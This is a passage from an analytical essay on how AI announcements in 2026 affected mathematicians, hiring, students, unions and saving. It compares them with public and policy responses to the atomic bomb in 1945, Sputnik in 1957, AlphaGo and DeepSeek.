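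Senior mathematicians have suggested that humans could specialise in "proof digestion", turning machine proofs into something people can understand and teach. More than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that. 凤凰网 reports that some doubted anyone would pay for this work, and that one compared the $40,000 annual cost of employing a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. The comparison leaves out teaching, which still gives universities a reason to employ mathematicians and probably gives this generation a few years to adapt.

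### What arXiv, departments and funders did

The quickest institution to act was arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists share papers before publication. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which depends on volunteers.

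Avasthi (2026) objected that volunteers' spare time would now determine how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which is hard on a careful author who makes one formatting mistake. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large teams can take turns uploading, because the limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education.

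Departments were slower, and more than half of the survey's respondents thought theirs had responded inadequately. Most departments had no clear rules on how much AI a paper could use or how hiring committees should judge such papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) proposed that committees rely less on papers and more on talks, discussions and oral exams, because a paper no longer proves that its author can do mathematics. This would make good mathematicians easier to recognise but would not create more jobs for them. In November the German Mathematical Society called for better conditions for young researchers, who are under the most pressure to publish.

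On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to the rise of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each promised $5 million, though Anthropic's share included computing and access to Claude. The money supports workshops and other efforts to check and understand AI results, much as AGMAI had recommended. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's pledge as a response to mathematicians' anger. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that most of it would go towards making sense of the companies' own output.

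At a panel in mid-November, four days before the Riemann announcement, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). It was still unclear whether universities would keep hiring. They plan posts a year or more ahead, so any fall in hiring would hardly have shown up by then.

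### Employers who act before the technology does

Many companies have changed their hiring because of what they expect AI to do. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs because AI could replace about 7,800 of them within five years. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told managers to show that AI could not do a job before they asked for more staff.

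Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). Sixty per cent said their organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI, and 29% said they were hiring fewer people. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. Executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales would have forced anyway, so the 60% is probably too high, but it is still far above the 2%.

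Employers can cut jobs too early. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and the next month the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. A company that quietly leaves vacancies unfilled gives a union no decision to challenge and can easily resume hiring. Hiring freezes may therefore be a more common response to an AGI announcement than mass layoffs, and they mostly hurt people who do not have a job yet.

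American payroll records fit this pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. The researchers could not observe employers' motives, so the figure does not separate work that AI had taken over from work that managers expected it to take over soon.

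### Students and unions

Students can act earlier than workers because they have invested less in any one career. TechCrunch's *The great computer science exodus* (2026) reports that computer science enrolment in the University of California system fell by 6% in 2025, after a 3% fall in 2024. In a survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of responding departments reported that fewer undergraduates were studying computing. AI was one possible reason. Another was that technology companies had been cutting jobs since 2022, after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Some students also moved towards AI. Enrolment grew at San Diego, the only campus in the system to introduce a dedicated AI degree in autumn 2025.

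A student who starts a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, so a believable announcement of AGI gives them little idea which subject to choose. Computer science looked like the safe choice until recently, and mathematics was often recommended to people who wanted to understand AI. If many students move into the same supposedly safe occupation, they may push down its wages before AI affects it.

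Unions have often tried to negotiate before AI could do their members' work. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, when chatbots could not write a usable film script. After 148 days they won a contract that requires studios to tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated, and bars studios from forcing writers to use AI. The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, negotiated advance notice of new technology and severance pay for people who lose their jobs to it. In early 2025 dockworkers on the American east coast won a contract that bars fully automated equipment.

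These unions had leverage because their employers still needed them. If studios could already have made films without writers, a strike would have cost them little. A union that waits for proof that AI can do its members' jobs may therefore wait too long to bargain. The mathematicians' association has less leverage, since OpenAI can produce proofs without its members and needs them mainly to explain and endorse the results.

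### The labour market in late 2026

None of this had caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 since October, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A change that small is well within the margin of error.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the around 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count includes layoffs for which companies used AI as an excuse, and leaves out jobs that companies did not fill. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above trend. The economy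 may have gained more jobs from AI so far than it lost, but an unemployed graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American unemployment, November 2026 | 4.0% | Hides losses in small occupations |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | Depends on what companies say |
| Construction jobs tied to data centres | 319,000 above trend | May end with the building boom |
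| Global call-centre jobs since December 2023 | −5.3% | Other causes may contribute |

Call centres are an example of gradual decline. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that the fall in employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association, which The Straits Times quoted in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies in rich countries may still be moving work abroad faster than they automate it.

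Call-centre chatbots handle a few more kinds of call each year, and managers replace fewer of the workers who leave, without any announcement like the one mathematicians got.

### What people do when they hear that AI is close

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to testing an AGI announcement experimentally in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In their study of about 2,400 American adults, people read a forecast that AI would transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. The forecasts made people only slightly more worried about losing jobs to AI soon, and hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income.

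Zhang had found something similar in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). In three experiments she convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Workers may care about the threat but think it is to somebody else's job.

Information about a person's own occupation has a stronger effect. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), told a random half of their German respondents how easily machines could do their job, which people had tended to underestimate. Those who were told became more worried about their future at work, and in highly automatable occupations their willingness to take further training rose by about five percentage points. A general announcement of AGI might therefore affect workers less than a demonstration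 that AI can do tasks in their own occupation, such as processing insurance claims, and mathematicians got a demonstration of that kind.

These experiments probably understate the effect of a real and credible announcement, because reading a paragraph in a survey affects people less than weeks of headlines and worried colleagues would. They also measured what people said rather than what they did. The polls of September 2026 likewise found plenty of worry about AI but little sign that people had changed how they lived.

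### Saving before the job is gone

People who fear losing their income often save more, which economists call precautionary saving. None of the three experiments measured this, but studies of ordinary job losses suggest that many workers foresee unemployment and prepare for it. Nathaniel Hendren, in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), found that American households cut their food spending by nearly 3% in the year before someone lost a job, and that spouses were more likely to start working. Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2016) found in Norwegian tax records that households built up savings in the years before unemployment.

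Suppose a credible announcement of AGI worries professionals whose households account for half of all consumer spending, and they cut their spending by 4%. For a household that spends $6,000 a month, this means $240 less, perhaps a few restaurant meals and a cheaper holiday. Total consumer spending then falls by

0.5 × 4% = 2%,

although nobody has yet lost a job. Consumer spending is roughly two thirds of the American economy, so demand falls by about 1.3% of GDP, enough to turn a year of slow growth into a mild recession. Restaurants and hotels then need fewer staff, and those workers also spend less. The chain of layoffs in Citrini's scenario starts when AI replaces people, but this one could start even if the AGI turned out to be useless.

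Several things could offset the fall. If the other half of consumer spending rose by 4%, the total would not change, and people whose shares had gone up or who expect AGI to make them rich might well spend more. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and saving less attractive. The ten-year Treasury yield was above 5% at the start of December 2026, so rates had room to fall, though worries about inflation would make the Federal Reserve more reluctant to cut. Congress could send people money or promise longer unemployment benefits. The promise might raise spending before anyone received a payment, because people with better insurance need smaller savings.

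Companies could also borrow the extra savings and invest them in data centres. This would keep total spending up, but it would not bring customers back to the restaurants. Investment might also fall if companies expected weaker sales.

The 4% in this example is an assumption, and American spending did not visibly collapse after the Astra claim. Few people believed that claim, and hardly anyone could connect it with their own job. If people believe a later announcement and can connect it with their jobs, saving is one of the first things to watch, because workers can cancel a holiday the same evening, even if they can't retrain in a week or persuade an employer to keep them.

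## The announcement of the atomic bomb in August 1945

The United States government announced the atomic bomb on Monday 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after dropping one on Hiroshima. The secret Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Employees at Hanford in Washington State, where the project produced plutonium, got their first official description of their work that afternoon from a special edition of the local newspaper. Its headline was "It's Atomic Bombs", according to the Oregon History Project.

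### Writing the news in advance

Eben Ayers, a White House press officer, handed reporters a 1,160-word statement at 11 a.m., while President Truman was still at sea, returning from the Potsdam conference (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”* (2006)). In April the army had borrowed William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, to help draft its publicity, as The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb* recounts. Laurence could not imitate a president's voice, so Arthur Page, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T, took over writing Truman's statement, according to the historian Wellerstein's *Editing Truman’s Announcement of the Bomb (1945)* (2012). A surviving draft, *President Truman's Press Conference Speech* (1945), leaves the target city's name blank. In a handwritten note, Truman approved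 releasing the statement, but no earlier than 2 August, when he expected the conference to be over (Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005)).

Truman said in the final text of *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima* (1945) that the bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT. Wellerstein puts the true figure at 13,000 to 16,000 tons. Truman also gave the project's cost as $2 billion, named its main sites, and promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power. He withheld the methods of production and did not mention radiation. He called Hiroshima "an important Japanese Army base", although most of the people there were civilians.

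William Consodine, an army lawyer, had sent Page four pages of objections in June. He wanted less praise for scientists and more for the army, and no mention of how the United States, Britain and Canada would share uranium from the Belgian Congo. Officials ignored most of this but took his advice on timing. They had planned to hold back a longer statement by Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, for about 12 hours. Consodine warned that reporters would fill the gap with guesses, so they released it immediately after Truman's.

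The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, issued an account that his predecessor, Winston Churchill, had written before leaving office. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) described Britain's early research, including a committee's 1941 finding that a bomb might be ready before the war ended. Neither Britain nor the United States revealed their 1943 agreement not to use the bomb without each other's consent.

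On 12 August the army published a much fuller document, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained nuclear fission, the reactors that made plutonium and several ways of separating the uranium needed for a bomb. It left out the details of how the bombs worked and most of the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what his staff could and could not discuss. Because much of the physics was already public and much of the engineering was not, readers came away with the impression Consodine had hoped to avoid, that physicists had done nearly everything.

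### The first weeks

Some of the people best qualified to judge the news did not believe it at first. British intelligence was holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording their conversations. When they heard the first report, Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research, doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. He had taken his own failure to build a bomb as a good reason to think that nobody else had built one. He changed his mind after a fuller BBC bulletin that evening. Japan's leaders sent the physicist Yoshio Nishina to Hiroshima, and he soon confirmed from the damage that the bomb was atomic.

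In the United States, fear accompanied the celebrations from the first day, as Paul Boyer showed in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). That evening the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told listeners that "we have created a Frankenstein" and that someone would eventually be able to use the weapon against Americans. The bar of the Washington Press Club was selling an "Atomic Cocktail". Not every editor grasped the scale of the story in time, and one front page collected in *The week of the atom bomb* (2012) gives far more space to an ordinary firebombing raid. By 8 August The Pittsburgh Press (*America at war! (1941-1945)*, 1945) had quoted a senator saying that people must "live together or die together" and run a story about heating an apartment house for a year with a handful of snow.

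Church leaders disagreed about the bomb. The Methodist bishop G. Bromley Oxnam and the lawyer John Foster Dulles, speaking for the Federal Council of Churches, warned that other countries would follow America's example and prepare "the sudden and final destruction of mankind". The Archbishop of Canterbury expected the discovery to make life easier and worried more about what people would do with their leisure. TIME's *Doubts & Fears* quotes both statements, along with newspaper readers who called the bombing "simply mass murder". The Catholic magazine Commonweal (2010) has reprinted part of its 24 August 1945 editorial, "Horror & Shame". TIME reported that Oxnam and Dulles praised American self-restraint after Japan surrendered, so some early moral judgements depended on how the war turned out.

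The general public was much less troubled.

| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | Do you approve of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities? | Approve 85%, disapprove 10% |
| National Opinion Research Center, September 1945 | What would you have done? | Bombed one city at a time 44%, wiped out cities in general 23%, bombed a place without people 26%, not used it 4% |
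| Gallup, September 1945 | Was developing the bomb a good idea? | Good idea 69% |

Gallup (2005) reports the August figures and dates the interviews to 10–15 August. Elsewhere, Gallup places the poll shortly after the emperor announced Japan's surrender and suggests that the surrender raised approval. But most of 10–15 August came before that announcement, though peace already looked close. In September, two thirds of respondents said they would have bombed at least one city (Pew Research Center, 2015). These polls do not measure what people thought of atomic energy apart from the victory it seemed to have brought. Support for having developed the bomb later fell from 69% to 55%, TIME reported, while the share who wanted to keep making bombs rose from 61% in May 1946 to 70%.

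Daily life and official routines hardly changed. According to TIME's *The Unmentionable*, strategists kept planning armies and navies as if the bomb did not exist, and ordinary people pushed it to the back of their minds, assuming somebody would find a way to control it.

### What share prices revealed

Shares in the Vanadium Corporation of America, a uranium producer, rose $3 on 7 August and another $4 the next day, to a new high, according to The Pittsburgh Press. TIME noted that the company had been one of the project's main suppliers but was little known outside the industry. The jump suggests that most investors had not worked out the secret beforehand.

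The wider market is a poor guide to what investors thought of the bomb, because an event study could not separate the bomb's effect on share prices from the effect of the war ending, which the bomb helped to bring about. *Peace Rumours Persist* (1945), in the New Zealand newspaper Timaru Herald, reported that rumours in July that Japan wanted peace had driven New York shares to a three-month low. Investors presumably expected peace to end military orders. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima, and Japan surrendered within another week.

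Investors also had few ways to buy into the new technology, because the American government owned the plants and the Canadian government had taken over Canada's first uranium mine (TIME's *Radioactive Bull*). After the war, speculators bid up almost any company with "atomic" or "nuclear" in its name, according to TIME.

A later episode shows that share prices can expose secret work. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute with military clients, wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used as fuel. His colleagues would not tell him, so he compared the share prices of companies that produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Only shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had soared. He circulated a memo about his finding, and RAND's head told him to withdraw it.

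The memo is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed the study from old newspapers. Lithium Corporation shares rose 73% between the end of 1953 and 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the United States first tested a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb. In March they gained another 28%, while the Dow Jones average rose 2.3% and the main beryllium producer fell 5%. The *New York Times* first reported that the test had involved a hydrogen bomb on 14 March.

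Alchian remembered the shares climbing from $2 or $3 in August to $13 in December, but they ended 1953 at $5.125 and reached $13 only in late March 1954. The size of the abnormal return depends on what counts as normal for the share. It barely moved over 1953 as a whole, so one baseline assumes that it normally matches the market's return. On that assumption, its abnormal return in March was about 26 percentage points. But the share gained an average of 17% a month in the three months before the test, and measured against those months, the abnormal return was only about 11 points. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) reports more rigorous tests, whose results support Alchian but vary somewhat with the baseline period.

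In 1952, *Popular Science* had suggested lithium as a possible fuel, and people who knew about government orders may have bought shares early. Alchian's method therefore works best when a secret project needs a lot of something that a small listed company sells. He also had a short list of metals and knew that the bomb existed. An investor would find it harder to detect a hidden AGI, because a developer might train one on the same chips it uses for everything else.

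### A year of laws and plans

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote to Stimson on 17 August about its military and political consequences. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* reports that many of his colleagues shared his concern. Most of them thought the secret could not last, and The New Republic's *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945) took the same view. Truman accepted much of this in a message to Congress on 3 October. TIME's *Heads Up* reports that he asked for a national commission, licensed private use of atomic energy and talks on international control.

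The same day, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have given broad powers to a part-time commission, allowed military officers to hold its top jobs, and set long prison sentences for scientists who breached secrecy. May's committee tried to finish its hearings in one day. Oppenheimer and a few other prominent scientists supported the bill, but many younger ones were furious. They went to Washington, explained nuclear physics to senators and reporters, and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Truman withdrew his support, and the May-Johnson bill never reached a vote in the full House.

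Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that put civilians in charge. Two months later, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for secrecy, and Congress toughened the bill. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a commission of five civilians and gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs. It made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could be sentenced to death. The scientists had won civilian control, but the secrecy rules were at least as harsh as those they had campaigned against.

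Efforts at international control were less successful. In March 1946 the State Department published a plan by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail because a country could openly build plants for electricity and then turn them to weapons, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. A country running such a plant itself would then be violating the agreement, whatever its purpose, and other countries would have time to react.

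The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* attributes the plan's failure to Soviet opposition. This is partly fair, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused any plan, but Baruch's terms also made it easy for him to refuse.

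Boyer argued that the scientists' campaign partly backfired. The scientists had frightened people to win support for international control, and when the talks failed, many of those people wanted more bombs. Gallup's later figures fit his account, although worsening relations with the Soviet Union could also explain them.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

The American government made the bomb, owned the factories and chose the day of the announcement, so Congress had no private company to nationalise. AGI developers have shareholders, customers and close competitors. The Soviet Union took four years to test its own bomb, whereas two of OpenAI's rivals came within three percentage points of Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 in little more than two months. A law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would be much harder to pass for AGI and might come too late to preserve a monopoly.

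Hiroshima also proved that the bomb existed, whereas no benchmark has settled whether Astra is AGI. Smyth could therefore leave out the details that would have helped a rival most. A company that announces AGI has to publish evidence to be believed, and some of that evidence may help competitors. Even a bare announcement can help them, because they learn from it that AGI is possible.

However, the explosion proved only that the weapon worked. Newspapers also promised almost free heat, but the first large nuclear power stations did not open until the mid-1950s. Similarly, many forecasts about AGI concern medicine, growth and jobs, and a real AGI system could exist without confirming any of them.

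In 1945 the atomic bomb was not for sale to the public and did not threaten ordinary Americans' jobs, so it was fairly obvious that governments should take charge of it. Congress barred private ownership of nuclear reactors until 1954, which disrupted little business at first because nobody yet had a practical nuclear power station to sell. Similar restrictions on a general-purpose AI would affect millions of people who already used earlier versions at work.

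Almost everyone believed the news of the bomb within days. It astonished nearly everyone outside the project, though not Stalin, whose spies had told him about the bomb. Most people could do little more than write to a newspaper. The project's scientists could do more, partly because they had been arguing about the consequences since before the announcement. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under the physicist James Franck had sent the government a report warning of an arms race, so when the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy appeared, the scientists already knew what they wanted instead.

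## The launch of Sputnik in October 1957

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on Friday 4 October 1957. Sputnik was a metal ball 22 inches across that weighed about 184 pounds and did little except transmit a beeping radio signal. The first satellite planned by Vanguard, the American satellite project, was going to weigh about three and a half pounds. John Hagen, who ran Vanguard, heard the news of Sputnik at a party in the Soviet embassy in Washington.

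Many Americans remember the launch as the start of a national panic, but surveys from the time support the view that people found it exciting and were not afraid at first. Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, gave that account in an interview for Wall's *Sputnik Moments*. His earlier *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* had called "hysteria" the only word that began to describe the mood on 5 October, and compared the effect on public opinion to Pearl Harbor.

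### What people thought at first

A year after the launch, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed these surveys at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958).

| Pollster | Finding |
|---|---|
| Gallup | About half were surprised by Sputnik |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the next great scientific advance to be American |
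| Minneapolis Star and Tribune, in Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |

Some of this calm came from ignorance. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore only about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and that share hardly changed after the launch, despite the newspaper coverage. The Minnesotans were also too optimistic, since the United States took almost four months to launch its own satellite.

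Michael concluded that any trauma was in Washington. Politicians had judged the public mood by the newspapers, whose coverage was far more excited than their readers were. The United States Information Agency may have made the same mistake. Its report *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (17 October 1957) described "near-hysteria" in the United States and warned that this was worrying friendly countries.

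Several of the surveys covered only one or two places, so they don't rule out alarm elsewhere. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. This doesn't necessarily mean that opinion had changed much, because 49% in the Opinion Research Corporation's survey already thought the United States was behind in some way, though most of them expected it to catch up.

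### Why Eisenhower's reassurance failed

At a press conference on 9 October, President Eisenhower said that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions about security by "one iota". He described the American satellite as a scientific project, separate from the missile programme. He said that he had approved its budget as it grew from $22 million to $110 million, and that nobody had ever asked him for money to speed it up (Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*).

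Eisenhower also had a reason for calm that he did not mention. The day before, the defence official Donald Quarles had told him that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour. Sputnik had crossed many countries' borders without any government protesting, which would make it easier to send up spy satellites later. Eisenhower asked Quarles about such a satellite, according to NASA. The next day he told reporters that watching other countries from space was a long way off.

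Eisenhower conceded that the launch proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket. This worried his critics, because a rocket that can put a heavy object into orbit may also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. He replied that nobody knew how accurate the Soviet missiles were. He was largely right not to panic, but much of the evidence was secret, so the public had to trust him.

Within 48 hours, newspapers were presenting Sputnik as proof of Soviet superiority in missiles, according to Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch. He seems to have been sincerely shocked, but he also saw an issue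 that could help his party and his career.

Military officers added to the alarm. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, warned that the Soviet Union would attack as soon as it had enough missiles to do so safely. The services were competing for money and missions, and a Hudson Institute study lists them among the groups that used the moment to their advantage. On 21 October the trade magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. People who had just heard there was nothing to worry about learned that the government had known about the missiles and kept quiet.

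In December Eisenhower's new science adviser, James Killian, told him that American missiles were probably behind only because the country had started later. The "missile gap" that many people feared never developed, and by 1963 American officials were asking what had happened to it.

### The fall in share prices

News of the launch came after the New York Stock Exchange had closed for the weekend. According to Kline (2012), the shares of 182 companies fell to new lows on Monday 7 October and none reached a high for the year. The Dow Jones average lost 2% that day and 4.4% over the week. TIME put the week's losses at $8.7 billion and described them as the end of "months of slow leak".

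The Dow had been falling since 12 July, and by the evening of 4 October it had dropped from about 521 to 462. It reached its low on 22 October, 19.4% below the July peak, according to the Museum of American Finance's *1957 Asian Flu Pandemic*. Nearly three fifths of the decline therefore came before Sputnik. A recession had also begun in August and lasted until the following April.

Shares in aircraft companies did worse than the market. Kline's article in Financial History reports that Boeing fell 3.6% at first and almost 4% more over the rest of the week, while Grumman lost almost 10%. This is odd, since an arms race should bring such companies more orders. One possible explanation is that Boeing built bombers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was saying that missiles would soon make bombers obsolete.

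The Dow fell another ten points on 21 October. A professor interviewed in the University Daily Kansan's *Economist Sizes Up Stock Market* (1957) blamed Sputnik and a crisis between Turkey and Syria, while TIME pointed to Wall Street's pessimism about business. Sputnik had been in orbit for 17 days by then, so the recession is the better explanation. Even if Sputnik caused all of the first week's fall, it had a smaller effect than the slump already under way.

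### From the second Sputnik to NASA

The mood changed after 3 November, when the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which was six times as heavy as the first and carried a dog named Laika. On 6 December the United States tried to launch its first satellite on live television. The Vanguard rocket rose about a yard, fell back and exploded. Launius compares the two Sputniks and the failed launch to three strikes in baseball, and thinks people became seriously worried only after the third.

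By then Johnson's hearings had been running for almost two weeks. Seventy-three witnesses eventually testified, including Hagen, who said Vanguard could have beaten Sputnik if the government had given it a higher priority. The army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. This eased the pressure on Eisenhower but did not stop the reforms.

The first new institution was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the Defense Department set up on 7 February 1958 to run advanced military research, including work on space. Congress considered several ways to organise civilian space research, such as giving it to the Atomic Energy Commission. One of Eisenhower's advisers warned that building a new agency from scratch would take too long. On 2 April, Eisenhower instead proposed expanding the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had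 studied flight for four decades, and he signed the law creating NASA on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October with a budget of about $340 million. Of its 8,240 staff, 8,000 came from the old committee (NASA).

In February, supporters of a quick Moon shot pressed their case to Eisenhower. He answered that he would rather have a good missile, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". He agreed to let work go ahead only if an existing rocket could do the job.

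### How school funding became national defence

The best evidence of how Sputnik changed policy is an education law. In the 1940s and 1950s the Senate repeatedly passed bills to give federal money to schools, but the House blocked them. Business groups objected to higher taxes and federal control, while disputes over racial segregation and Catholic schools divided the bills' supporters.

Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, saw that Sputnik offered a way around these obstacles. He had a memo placed on top of the messages for the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, who summoned the staff within ten minutes of reaching his office. They collected ideas from scientific societies and had a bill by January. McClure called it the National Defense Education Act, a title he considered "God-awful" but almost impossible to attack. When opponents complained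 of socialism, supporters could quote Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb (all from the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act*, 1983).

McClure was proud of the memo and may have exaggerated its importance, but Mary Jolley remembered the same reaction in the House. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, she recalled that Representative Carl Elliott, who was already holding hearings on education, told his colleagues to hurry home, saying, "This is our chance to do something."

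Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958 and described it as an "emergency undertaking" that would end after four years (Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act*). The Hechinger Report puts the act's cost at $887 million. Congress kept renewing parts of it, and the student loans it created, later called Perkins loans, lasted until 2017.

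The political scientist John Kingdon later used the term "policy window" for a short period when a widely recognised problem, an existing proposal and politicians willing to act come together. Sputnik drew attention to the problem and gave politicians a reason to act, but most of the proposals already existed. Sputnik also affected which proposals could pass. Campaigners had mainly wanted school buildings and higher teacher pay before the launch. These were hard to present as defence, so the money went to loans and to teaching science, mathematics and languages.

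Haste also caused problems. A Republican staff member suggested a loyalty oath for people who received money under the act, and Hill accepted it at the end of a long session, expecting to remove it later. Universities protested for years before Congress repealed the most disputed part in 1962.

### AlphaGo and policy in East Asia

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would invest one trillion won, about $860 million, in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials had reportedly been planning part of the programme already, which would explain the quick announcement.

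The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He reported that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Less than two months later, China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a target of one trillion yuan in annual output for the core AI industry by that year.

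The match against Ke Jie is very unlikely to have caused the plan, because ministries had begun preparing it long before. The Chinese premier had already included AI in his annual report to the legislature that March. The earlier match is a more plausible influence. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* in 2017 that it had been a sort of Sputnik moment. Elsa Kania, a researcher on the Chinese military, found that it had greatly impressed officers who studied future wars.

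But China's interest in AI also began before either match. The government had included AI in its "Internet Plus" strategy in July 2015, and members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering were already working on proposals for a larger national effort. The American government published its own AI research strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act. AlphaGo probably helped their proposals win attention and money sooner, much as Sputnik helped Hill's education bill. The comparison fits less well in other ways, since AlphaGo was built by a company rather than a hostile government, and nobody thought it could be used to destroy a Chinese city.

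### DeepSeek and policy in the United States

On 26 January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day, as Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump said the Chinese model should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

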